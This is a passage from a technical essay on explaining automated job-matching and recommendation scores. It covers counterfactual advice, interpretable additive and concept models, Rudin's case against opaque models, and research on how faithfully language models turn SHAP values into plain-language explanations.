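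A company that gives only one or two counterfactuals chooses which ones the person sees. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that could explain how to qualify for the loan most profitable to itself, leaving the borrower unaware that a different change would get her a lower interest rate. A job site that sold courses would have a similar reason to recommend a certificate. Barocas and colleagues propose that companies at least disclose how they generate their explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the person's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. Disclosure seems easier to achieve, and without it nobody outside the company can tell whether the choice was self-serving.

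These objections mostly apply to counterfactuals used as advice. They matter less when someone uses a counterfactual to contest a decision, because "without the gap you would have scored 80" is equally true whether removing the gap would be easy, hard or impossible.

### Advice that stops working

A person may need months to follow advice, and the company may retrain its model in the meantime. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the company keep using the old model for that person, or promise her the better result if she makes the change within a set period. This works best for a lender, which can usually make one more loan. An employer with three openings can't promise one to everybody who follows its advice. It could promise to score an applicant with the old model, but she could still lose to stronger applicants.

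People also read more into a counterfactual than it states. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses a loan applicant who assumes that earning more than the recommended amount will do no harm, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. Neither is guaranteed in a complex model. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that favours people with two to four years in their job but disfavours those with five or more. A company can prevent such a reversal by requiring the model to respond to an input in only one direction, or it can test the range over which the advice holds and include that range in the message.

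Sometimes the advice itself causes the model to change. Suppose a model rewards a fashionable word because strong candidates used it in the past. If the service recommends the word to everyone, weak candidates will add it too, and the word will no longer earn points after the model is retrained. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) found that standard counterfactuals often fail in this way when they target inputs that don't cause the outcome the model predicts.

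Companies call it gaming when people change an input without changing what it is supposed to measure. For example, if the applicant's gap lasted from January 2023 to February 2024, she could list her jobs by year only, and the software might no longer detect it. Wachter and colleagues reply that a limited number of counterfactuals reveals too little to allow much gaming. That may be true for one person, but applicants can share the explanations they receive. Barocas and colleagues have a better answer, which is to use inputs that directly help cause the outcome. If a service scored a well-designed work sample, the surest way for an applicant to score higher would be to do better work. When an input is easy to fake and says little about ability, the risk of gaming is a reason to drop the input rather than keep it secret.

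### Asking a language model for its own counterfactuals

A service that scores people with a language model might skip the search and ask the model what would have changed its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on this task. The models made yes-or-no predictions about income, house prices and heart disease from two to four facts. Each dataset contained every combination of the permitted values (between 1,600 and 1,936 combinations), so the researchers could collect a model's answer to every possible input and find the smallest change that would actually alter its answer.

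They then asked each model to revise an input so that its prediction would have been different, and gave it the revised input in a fresh conversation to see whether the prediction changed. On the income task, the prediction changed 97.14% of the time on average. But the revisions were usually much larger than necessary. Across all the models and tasks, only 2.89% were the smallest possible change. OpenAI's o3 changed its prediction every time, but when asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Such a revision doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

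When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models found it more often, in 14.9% of cases, but they now tended to change too little. On the income task, the share of revisions that altered the prediction fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. An applicant who followed such advice would usually get the same result.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for these failures. Llama 3.3 70B's predictions were stable except close to the dividing line, and 91.4% of its failed revisions on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The arithmetic wasn't too hard for the stronger models either, since o3 always picked the closest of four inputs in a separate test. DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning suggests another cause. In 30 samples, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the revised input, and it often wrote as if some other model would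 decide. Telling it to predict its own answer step by step raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

These results and those of the later prediction study that Mayne also led, in which explanations helped readers predict the models' answers, can both hold. A reader can learn from an explanation that a bigger house gets a higher valuation without learning how big it has to be, and recourse depends on knowing how big. The tasks were much simpler than judging a résumé, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may do better, though among the seven tested, more capable models were not clearly more reliable.

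A service can avoid most of the damage by running each proposed change through the scoring model and discarding any that wouldn't have changed the result before anyone sees them. The remaining changes would have worked on the model that scored the applicant, though they may not be small or practical. An ordinary search program can then try smaller changes, using the language model only to score them.

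## Can a matching model be built so that its reasons are part of its calculation?

Services have to search for counterfactuals or average over baselines because nobody can understand their scoring models by reading them. Designers could instead restrict a model's form so that the steps that produce the score also explain it. The model might add up separate contributions, estimate a few named concepts before scoring, or select a short passage and score the pair from that alone. Each design still leaves part of the calculation unexplained.

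### Adding up curves

A generalised additive model learns one curve for each input and adds up their heights:

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The curve for years of experience might rise for eight years and then fall, so anyone looking at the plot can see that a ninth year would lower the score. This holds for every applicant because no input alters the effect of another. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that contributions in a basic model of this kind are very easy to isolate. When an applicant's file is compared with any single baseline file, each input's Shapley share is the difference in its curve's height between the two files.

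The toy formula, s = 40 + 10A + 10B + 20AB − 15C, isn't additive, because its 20-point bonus needs both matches. A designer could make it additive by splitting the bonus equally:

s = 40 + 20A + 20B − 15C

The applicant still gets 65, and the service can accurately tell her that she gained 20 points for skills and 20 for her job title, and lost 15 for the gap. But other people's scores change.

| Applicant without a gap | Original formula | Additive formula |
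|---|---|---|
| Neither match | 40 | 40 |
| Skill match only | 50 | 60 |
| Job-title match only | 50 | 60 |
| Both matches | 80 | 80 |

Someone with only the skill match now scores 60 instead of 50, and would move ahead of an internal candidate on 55. The original formula was only a prediction too, so whether this is a mistake depends on how such people do in the job. If people with the skills but no experience in the role are rarely successful hires, the additive formula misses a real pattern that the original captured.

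The designer can keep the bonus by adding a term for a chosen pair of inputs. For two yes-or-no inputs, that term is a table of four numbers, so the original toy formula already has this form. The service could tell the applicant that she got 10 points for skills, 10 for her title and 20 for having both, without dividing the bonus between the two.

For two numerical inputs, the term is a surface that a designer can draw as a contour map. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces learned by existing methods are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or to check against what she knows about the subject. A company could therefore publish its whole formula and still leave readers unable to follow it. Koike's model restricts each surface to a simple smooth hill. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted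 surfaces.

An additive model also doesn't show why its curves have the shape they do. *FlagGAM* (2026), which describes an additive model built from learned rules, warns that such rules may reflect bias, faulty measurement or data collection methods. The −15 is exactly how much the gap lowered the applicant's score, but it isn't evidence that people with gaps do worse work.

A simple formula can also have opaque inputs. Suppose a service multiplies "semantic similarity" by 60, adds 20 points for a matching title and subtracts 15 for a gap, with the similarity calculated by a two-tower model. An applicant with a similarity of 0.9 gets 54 points from that factor, and a rival with 0.7 gets 42. If they are equal on everything else, the 12-point difference comes from an opaque model, even though the service can truthfully describe its formula as a simple sum. The service should at least report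 how much of the variation between applicants' scores comes from the similarity factor.

### Scoring through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model estimates a short list of named properties from the résumé and the job description, such as "has the core skills" or "has managed people". A simple formula then calculates the score from these estimates alone. HireVue's system has roughly this structure, since it takes a fixed average of a language model's ratings. People can inspect how the formula turns the properties into a score, but the step that estimates the properties from the text is usually as opaque as any other neural network.

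This design lets people correct the model. If it records that a nurse has never managed anyone, but her résumé describes running a ward, a recruiter can change that value and recalculate the score. An ordinary cross-encoder has no such value to change.

But information can leak through the concepts. Suppose a model has concepts for skills and job title but none for gaps, and calculates

s = 10 + 50 × skills + 20 × title

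The model is trained to predict past outcomes, and gaps in work history help predict them. It may therefore learn to give a skills value of 1.0 to someone with an unbroken work history and 0.7 to someone with the same skills and a gap. If both have a matching title, the first person scores 80 and the second 65. The service could tell the second person that a slightly weak skill match lowered her score by 15 points, which would report the formula correctly, but her skills are no weaker than the first person's.

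Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would stop this leak, but it would also ignore real differences in skill, and a gap could still change a borderline value from 1 to 0. The designer could also train the concept step separately, on labels from people who judged only skills, but that requires many labelled résumés. An auditor can look for leaks with a changed-input test, which adds a gap to a file and checks whether the skills value changes.

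### Selecting a passage and hiding the rest

In a select-then-predict model, one network selects a few phrases and a second network scores the applicant using only those phrases. A service that shows her the selected phrases can guarantee that no other words reached the scoring network, which it could not guarantee by showing her attention weights.

The selection doesn't show how the second network used it. "Led a team of four" might have raised or lowered the score. The selection also doesn't show why the first network, which has read the whole résumé, chose those words. When the two networks train together, they can develop a kind of code. The first might select "Java developer, 2019–2022" if the résumé contains a gap and "Java and Python" if it doesn't. The second could then learn to give lower scores to selections with dates. The applicant would see a line about Java as the reason for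 a low score that was caused by the gap.

Selecting passages is also harder for rejected applicants, because a passage can't show what is missing. To show a gap in a work history, the selection would have to include the dates on either side of it. If the model lowered someone's score for never mentioning leadership, there would be no words to select. The selection would also need to include the relevant line of the job description, because the score depends on both the applicant and the job.

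### Rudin's argument for replacing opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, organisations should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Interpretable models are restricted in form so that a person can use them or so that they respect known facts about the subject.

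One argument for building the reasons into the model is that any separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. A completely faithful explanation would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reader cannot tell whether her own case is in the other 10%.

Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs may give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted COMPAS scores with a formula that included race and concluded that the tool depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a formula with race in it can imitate a model that doesn't use race.

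Opaque scores also raise practical problems. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), assuming independent errors. Opaque scores are also hard to combine with outside information. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Similarly, a recruiter who knows that an applicant spent her gap caring for a parent can add back 15 points with the open formula, but has to guess at the adjustment with an opaque score.

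Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that predicts arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of these conditions:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- a person with more than three previous offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar error rates. A program found the rules by minimising

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

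With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if this reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

Rudin argues that accurate models need not be opaque, particularly when they use structured data with meaningful inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results let the team find faults in the data, which improved accuracy much more. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest that asked for opaque models with explanations. Interpretable models performed just as well as opaque ones, and an additive model won a prize.

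Rudin argues that an accurate simple model may often exist because limited data usually allows many different models to reach nearly the same accuracy. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. This conjecture is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for a particular task or that anyone can find it.

Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid an opaque model whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would make organisations report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the first rule so that deployers must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely or never be deployed for such decisions. Such proof is very hard to provide,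 so the rule would nearly ban opaque models for these decisions. The weaker rule seems a better start for hiring, where it would at least produce the missing comparisons.

### Replies to Rudin

The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to a substitute for the whole model, not to every statement about one score. "Without the gap you would have scored 80" is entirely true of the original toy formula and much shorter than it. Rudin answers that such statements don't help someone who has to combine the score with other information. That is a fair objection, but it only shows that the statements are incomplete.

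A simple model also doesn't help people who never see it. Rudin observes that, judging by its own documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. The main obstacle is commercial, because few customers would pay to license a model with only three rules. If a job site replaced its neural network with the additive toy formula but kept the formula secret, the applicant would understand her score no better than before.

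An open formula also doesn't automatically make sense to its readers. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy settings that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable. This supports Rudin on accuracy but weakens the assumption that restricting a model's form is enough to make it easier to understand.

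The most important reply for job matching is that Rudin's claim is strongest when the data are already organized into meaningful columns, and a résumé is free text. For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture, such as a sparrow's head or throat, with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were built from. The comparison is part of the calculation, but the network still learns what counts as similar. A résumé model built this way would have the same opaque part as the "semantic similarity" factor.

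### How much accuracy is lost?

Recent comparisons mostly find small losses in predictive performance. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An opaque model reached 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, so the additive model would misorder about 17 more of every 1,000 such pairs.

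The paper uses this result to argue against replacing opaque models. It builds a predictor from each explanation method's output and checks how much accuracy remains. The gap was small, so it concludes that an organisation can keep the opaque model, explain it afterwards and lose little. But, as with the prediction tests on self-explanations, a good average can hide a penalty that affects only a few people.

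The paper also describes a programming mistake that reversed the direction of every explanation from LIME, the local surrogate method. The developers found the mistake and added an automatic check. A service that missed it would have told people that their strengths had counted against them. The mistake illustrates Rudin's warning that engineers who pair an opaque model with an explainer have two models to troubleshoot.

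*XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to have interpretable internal features. The network beat other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. It matched every opaque baseline on two datasets and was slightly behind the best of them on another. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* reports work by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks, where decision trees and similar models were only slightly less accurate than opaque combinations of models.

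These studies used data that already came in tables, so they provide little evidence of how much accuracy would be lost by replacing a language model that reads résumés. A small average loss may also be concentrated on particular people, just as the toy formula's error is concentrated on applicants with only one match.

### A recommender that exposes part of its calculation

Leng, Liu and Ruiz (2026), in *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*, tried to build usable reasons into a more complex model. Their system, MG-GAT, predicts how many stars a user of the review site Yelp will give a business. It links each business to "neighbours", such as nearby places or places with the same customers, and each user to their friends on the site.

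To weigh a neighbouring restaurant l of a recommended restaurant j, the model first calculates

e = p·xⱼ + q·xₗ

Here xⱼ and xₗ list the two restaurants' attributes, such as takeaway service or bike parking, and p and q are learned coefficients. The model shrinks e if it is negative, then converts the results for all the neighbours into positive weights that add up to 1:

αₗ = exp(eₗ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

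Two neighbours with values of 2 and 1 would get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The model mixes the neighbours' lists of numbers in these proportions to help describe the recommended restaurant. Leng and colleagues call the weights the Neighbor Importance Graph and the coefficients Feature Relevance. The model uses both to calculate its prediction, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

The rest of the calculation is harder to follow. The mixture passes through further nonlinear layers, and the restaurant's attributes enter again by a separate route. The model then adds a learned list of numbers with no named meaning and compares the result with a similar list for the user. A neighbour with a weight of 0.73 might therefore have raised the predicted rating, lowered it or hardly changed it. Leng and colleagues accept this limit and don't claim that their signals are causal explanations.

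A language model, GPT-4o, then writes the text using a few of the most heavily weighted neighbours that the user has rated highly and a few attributes selected with the help of the coefficients. It must list the evidence it uses, and the system rejects any draft that cites a restaurant or attribute outside the permitted set. In the toy case, this rule would have blocked the sentence about leadership.

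However, the method for choosing attributes ranks them by the size of their contribution to e and ignores the sign, so it can pick one that reduced a neighbour's weight. It also counts the recommended restaurant's own attributes, which add the same amount to e for every neighbour. If all the values of e are positive, this shared amount doesn't change the weights, so the text can cite an attribute that had no effect on them.

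The written explanation leaves out some influences on the recommendation. According to the supplement to the journal version, *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*, the language model receives no information about the weights given to a user's friends. If friends were the main reason for a recommendation, the explanation would still cite chicken wings.

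The final choice between drafts depends on more than accuracy. Other prompts have the language model rate each draft for six qualities, including transparency and persuasiveness, and a pilot study of user engagement set the weight of each quality. In the pilot's pooled results, persuasiveness predicted willingness to click about four times as strongly as transparency did (0.306 against 0.078). The system therefore favours drafts that people are likely to act on, although it may cite only permitted evidence.

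### The price on Yelp

Leng and colleagues trained the model on ratings from 2009 to 2016 and tested it on ratings from 2018. The table shows the root mean squared error, which measures the typical error in stars and gives large mistakes more weight, and the share of a user's pairs of businesses that the model ranked correctly.

| Region and version | Error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
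| Ontario, with feature breakdown | 1.210 | 60.5% |
| Ontario, without it | 1.130 | 61.3% |
| Pennsylvania, with feature breakdown | 1.249 | 60.2% |
| Pennsylvania, without it | 1.217 | 64.5% |

Leng and colleagues consider the loss modest and recommend the more open version. The loss is larger in Ontario than in Pennsylvania when measured by error alone. The reverse is true when it is measured by ranking, and in Pennsylvania the open version gets about 4 more pairs in 100 wrong. Ranking probably matters more for a matching service that produces shortlists.

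These figures also don't show all the accuracy lost by making the model interpretable, because the more accurate version still exposes its neighbour weights and loses only the breakdown into attributes. Both versions keep the later layers that nobody can read. Compared with the strongest rival model, the open version was slightly worse in Ontario (1.210 against 1.203) and practically equal in Pennsylvania (1.249 against 1.250).

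### The hallucination audit and the user experiment

Leng and colleagues also checked how often the explanations contained factual errors. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o sometimes gave one restaurant an attribute that belonged to another. Three people reviewed explanations for 102 restaurants and found at least one unsupported or contradictory statement in 24.24% of them. With the restricted evidence and draft selection, the rate fell to 9.8%.

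This is a useful improvement, but the reviewers compared the text with the facts in the prompt and didn't test whether those facts had affected the predicted rating. The remaining errors are understandable, because checking a list of permitted names can't catch a draft that attaches a permitted attribute to the wrong permitted restaurant.

For the user experiment, Leng and colleagues recruited 1,900 people and kept 1,363 after attention checks. Participants answered on behalf of their closest friend. They gave some of the friend's preferences, read about two restaurants that the friend had supposedly liked, and saw a recommendation for a third. One group got no explanation, and the others got one of four kinds:

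- similarity to the restaurants the friend had liked
- the tastes of the friend's own social circle
- features selected by SHAP and put into words by GPT-4o
- the MG-GAT text

The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7, as Leng and colleagues report it.

| Statement | None | Similar places | Social | SHAP | MG-GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation matched the friend's interests | 4.77 | 5.47 | 5.48 | 4.83 | 5.82 |
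| The friend would try other recommendations | 4.31 | 5.02 | 4.97 | 4.81 | 5.24 |
| The explanation increases confidence in the system | – | 4.73 | 4.76 | 4.73 | 5.35 |
| The explanation shows the basis of the recommendation | – | 4.89 | 5.03 | 5.64 | 5.83 |

The MG-GAT text got the highest average on every question. Its advantage over SHAP was statistically clear for trust, persuasiveness and satisfaction, but not for understanding the basis of the recommendation (p = 0.097). Understanding is closest to the purpose of an explanation, but participants reported only whether they thought they understood, and they had no way to check whether the stated basis was true.

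For the comparison with SHAP, Leng and colleagues trained a separate model on restaurant attributes and applied SHAP to that. The two texts therefore explained different models, so the experiment can't show that built-in reasons work better than an explanation added afterwards to the same model.

The wording of the scenario may also have favoured MG-GAT. In the example in the supplement, every participant first read that both of the friend's favourite restaurants had chicken wings, bike parking and a casual atmosphere. The MG-GAT text then praised the new restaurant for these same things, while the SHAP text mentioned takeaway food, Wi-Fi and a lively bar. A text that repeats the tastes a participant has just read about will probably seem more relevant, whatever model produced it.

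The attention checks are another concern. If each condition started with 380 people, the checks removed about 15% of the group that saw no explanation, 39% of the SHAP group and 34% of the MG-GAT group. The people who remained were similar across groups in age, gender, race and experience with Yelp, but they may have differed in patience or interest. Leng and colleagues present the results as a comparison of complete explanation strategies and don't claim to isolate the effect of any one component.

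They expect the approach to work for another recommender only if that model exposes specific evidence for each prediction, people can trace that evidence to observable attributes, and the text generator is limited to that evidence. They haven't tested it on other designs. The additive toy formula easily meets the first two conditions, but an ordinary two-tower model meets neither.

Neighbour-based reasons would also be harder to check in hiring than in restaurant recommendations. A diner can compare a new restaurant with two that she remembers. If a service told an applicant that her résumé resembled those of three people who had failed their interviews, she couldn't check the comparison without seeing their files.

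## Can computed reasons be put into plain words without becoming false?

A fully open formula gives applicants numbers, but many would rather have a sentence. In grounded narration, a language model writes that sentence using only reasons that a program has already computed from the scoring model. This should rule out the remark about leadership, because no program computed a contribution for it. But the language model can still misstate, omit or add to a computed reason, so a service has to check the sentence as well as the numbers.

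### From the numbers to the sentence and back

For the applicant who came fourth, grounded narration would take four steps:

1. A program computes the contributions. Compared with an outside applicant who has neither match and no gap, she gains 20 points for skills and 20 for her job title, and loses 15 for the gap.
2. The program selects the contributions to report.
3. A language model turns them into a sentence.
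4. A second language model reads the sentence without seeing the numbers and lists what it claims about each factor. A program compares the claims with the numbers and rejects the sentence if they differ.

Choosing which contributions to include can distort an explanation as much as the wording can. A common rule keeps the largest contributions, positive or negative. If the service keeps two, it drops the gap, so the language model never receives the only factor that lowered her score.

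A sentence can go wrong in several ways, even when all the numbers are correct:

| Error | Wrong version | Right version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | "Your job title counted against you." | "Your job title added 20 points." |
| Wrong order of importance | "The gap in your work history mattered more than your skills." | "Your skills added 20 points, and the gap took off 15." |
| A cause that nobody computed | "Your lack of leadership experience lowered your score." | "The formula doesn't consider leadership experience." |
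| The decisive factor left out | "Your skills and job title both raised your score." | "Your skills and job title raised your score, but the gap took off 15 points." |
| An invented story | "The gap took off 15 points because your skills may be out of date." | "The gap took off 15 points." |

The sentence that leaves out the gap is especially hard to catch because everything in it is true. Which factor mattered most also depends on the baseline. Compared with a typical shortlisted applicant, she differs only in the gap, so it would be right to tell her that the gap mattered more than her skills. The explanation she receives therefore has to include the comparison.

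### What reading back can catch

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, proposed a read-back check for texts based on SHAP values. GPT-4o reads each text and extracts every factor's direction, its place in the order of importance and any value the text gives for it. For each of these three,

accuracy = correct claims / claims the text makes

To test the extraction, the researchers shuffled the SHAP values before a language model wrote 60 texts, and the check flagged all 60 as wrong. It also flagged 8 of 60 texts that the researchers had written themselves. Seven of those 8 contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, so even people who know the method well make these errors.

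However, the applicant's original message would get a perfect score for direction on this accuracy measure. The message correctly presents her skills as a strength, and the measure excludes any factor that isn't an input to the scoring model, such as leadership. It also covers only the claims in a text, so leaving out the gap doesn't lower the score. A service also needs to reject any text that cites a factor outside the list, as Leng and colleagues' restaurant recommender did, and any text that omits a factor on the list.

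Invented stories are harder to catch because the service has no number to compare them with. SHAP can show that the gap took off 15 points, but not why the model learned to penalise gaps. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect unreasonable stories by their perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. When they rewrote 47 such statements by hand to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. But when language models had to explain numbers with the directions reversed, the perplexity of their stories did not consistently rise, and for two of the four models it fell. A language model can write an ordinary justification for a false claim, and "Your skills may be out of date" would sound reasonable whatever the scoring model had learned.

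### Plausible falsehoods

In the experiment with reversed directions, the language models received tables in which, for example, scoring goals lowered a football team's chance of having the man of the match. The models should have reported what the tables showed, but between 15% and 31% of the directions in their texts matched the original, unreversed values. Ordinary error would have produced about 4%. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that the models were making an unreasonable table sound more plausible.

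A language model may explain a score with the reason most people would expect instead of the actual one, which is a serious weakness in a tool for explaining opaque models. Suppose a scoring model had learned to reward gaps in work history because of a fault in its training data. A language model might still tell an applicant that her gap had lowered her score, which would hide the fault that an auditor most needs to find.

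Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found the same tendency without altering any numbers. They took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four public datasets on credit, employment and education. Five language models then explained the three largest SHAP contributions to each person's prediction. The table gives the share of correct claims.

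| Language model | Values | Directions | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

These rates are for single claims, and one message usually makes several. If errors were independent, a message stating three directions would get at least one wrong about 4% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1 − 0.986³) and about 64% of the time with GPT-4o mini. Newer models may do better, but services often choose small models because they are cheap. LinkedIn uses a small model to write its explanations, although it trained that model specially for the task.

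Most of the errors about a factor's direction (86%) presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad result. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Its rationales linked longer experience with stability and commitment.

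For a third of the students, none of the three largest contributions supported the bad result, because a predicted 10% risk of failing was enough to assign them to extra classes. An honest message would have told such a student that her three main factors counted in her favour, but that her estimated risk was still above the limit. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B sometimes presented strengths as risks instead, so students who had never failed a class read that their record showed past challenges. Some students read in GPT-4o mini's messages that their poor health could affect their performance, although the prompt stated that the prediction model didn't use health.

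These errors were also more common for some groups than others. More women than men in the employment data had one to five years of experience, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding gender from the language model wouldn't fix this, because the error came from the years of experience. The two most accurate models showed no significant differences between groups.

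Even a true statement can make an explanation worse by taking up space needed for other information. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained law school rejections, 38% of its explanations to non-white applicants included a disclaimer that race and gender had played no part, compared with only 12% of those to white applicants. The explanations were limited to 250 words, and those with a disclaimer mentioned fewer of the applicant's other characteristics. A service that needs such a disclaimer could print it separately, in the same words for everyone.

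### JobMatchAI's audit

*JobMatchAI* applies grounded narration to job search. The system rates a candidate and a job from 0 to 1 on six factors and adds the ratings with these default weights:

score = 0.35 × skills + 0.25 × experience + 0.15 × location + 0.10 × salary + 0.10 × semantic similarity + 0.05 × company preference

A language model receives the six ratings and the links between skills that support them, but not the résumé or the advertisement. It therefore can't raise anyone's score, but it could still describe the score wrongly. The developers checked for such errors by auditing 95 explanations written for 16 user profiles.

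| Check | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Mentions the factor that contributed most | 67 of 95 (70.5%) |
| Presents factors rated below 0.5 as weaknesses | 86 of the 91 with such a factor (94.5%) |
| Makes no unsupported claims | 95 of 95 (100%) |

The last result is encouraging, though the sample is too small to rule out an error rate of about 3%. The first result varied greatly with the score. The text mentioned the top factor in 93.8% of strong matches but only 58–59% of medium and weak ones, so people with poor results got the least complete accounts of what had counted for them. According to the developers, the language model concentrated on mismatches when the match was weak. They used keywords to find mentions of the top factor, so they may also have missed some indirect ones.

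The omission may be less harmful than it appears from these figures. Suppose a candidate is rated 0.6 for skills, 0 for location and 0.5 for everything else, giving her a score of 46 out of 100. Skills contribute the most, at 21 points, but location loses her the most points, since it could have added 15 and added none. A text that explained the problem with location and left out her skills would fail the first check, although it would include what she probably most wants to know. A better audit would check separately for the largest gain and the largest loss.

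The audit also didn't check whether the ratings were true of the candidate. The résumé reader found only 12% of the skills in a set of labelled résumés, although 94% of those it found were correct. *JobMatchAI* can therefore accurately report that a missing skill lowered someone's score even though her résumé lists that skill. She could at least spot the error from that sentence, which is an advantage over a vague one. The developers found that another reader caught about half the skills and improved the ranking, though it also produced more false ones. They plan to redesign theirs.

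In a pilot with 20 people, 15 of them looking for work, participants rated the explanations 4.17 out of 5 for helpfulness. They were less sure they would use the system for a real job search (3.58). The pilot had no comparison group and included no recruiters.

### Stories that go beyond the numbers

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, introduced XAIstories, in which GPT-4 turns SHAP values or counterfactuals into a short narrative rather than just a list of factors. For SHAP values, the prompt specifies a "plausible, fluent story" of no more than eight sentences that uses the largest contributions and ends with a summary.

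In one survey, members of the public found the stories convincing 93.2% of the time. In another, 68 people answered questions about credit decisions, using a story for some and a SHAP chart for others. They chose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons 83.8% of the time with a story and 33.8% with a chart. With a story, they also predicted the effect of a change in the inputs more accurately (64.7% against 48.5%). This is good evidence that stories communicate better than SHAP charts, but Martens and colleagues didn't report a systematic check of the stories against the SHAP values.

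One of their own examples shows why a check is necessary. According to the data, a rejected loan applicant rents his home and has less than 100 German marks in savings, but the story describes him as a homeowner with "significant" savings. A read-back check on values would catch the error about his home. The error about his savings is harder to catch automatically because the story gives the right amount but describes it wrongly.

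In another example, a story went beyond a correct counterfactual. An image classifier had labelled a lighthouse as a missile, but changed its answer when a program blurred a cloud. GPT-4 explained that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. That may be right, but the experiment showed only that the cloud mattered. The word "might" correctly marks the explanation as uncertain, but a reader could easily miss it. Some data scientists in the surveys complained that the stories made assumptions beyond the facts.

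*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to automate quality control, paired a Narrator that writes texts from SHAP and similar explanations with a Grader that scores them for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Zytek and colleagues reported that scoring remained difficult in complex domains. If the scores were averaged, good prose could also make up for a false reason given to a rejected applicant, so a service should reject inaccurate texts before it considers style.

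In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) built a recommender for hotels, films and restaurants that bases its written explanations on computed reasons. A language model extracts customers' needs and products' features from reviews, and a program groups them into named clusters. A second model, built from many decision trees, predicts whether a customer will like a product. SHAP identifies the clusters that most influenced the prediction, and a language model connects them in a sentence of 20 to 30 words, such as one that matches a hotel's dining options to a guest's wish for convenience.

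The recommender predicted customers' opinions about as well as the other systems it was compared with. Its F1 scores, which balance false alarms against misses on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.73 for hotels, 0.72 for films and 0.65 for restaurants. Sani and colleagues judged the explanations by checking whether they mentioned the need and the feature in each customer's actual review. The explanations mentioned the need in 50–57% of cases and the feature in 24–50%, which was better than most of the other systems.

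That test can't establish faithfulness, because it compares the text with what a customer wrote and not with the SHAP values. Sani and colleagues describe a prompt that contains the names of the influential clusters and the overall prediction, but not the direction of each cluster's effect. If the overall prediction is positive, the language model could praise a feature that lowered it. Comparing the text with the SHAP values would reveal this error.

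The instruction to connect a need with a feature can also make a rationale false. SHAP may show that a guest's interest in cleanliness and a hotel's record on cleanliness each raised the prediction, without showing that the model compared the two. "This hotel meets your need for cleanliness" would then claim a connection that SHAP did not show. The same mistake is easy to make in job matching, where almost every rationale presents an applicant's experience as meeting a requirement.

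### Accurate narration of a misleading number

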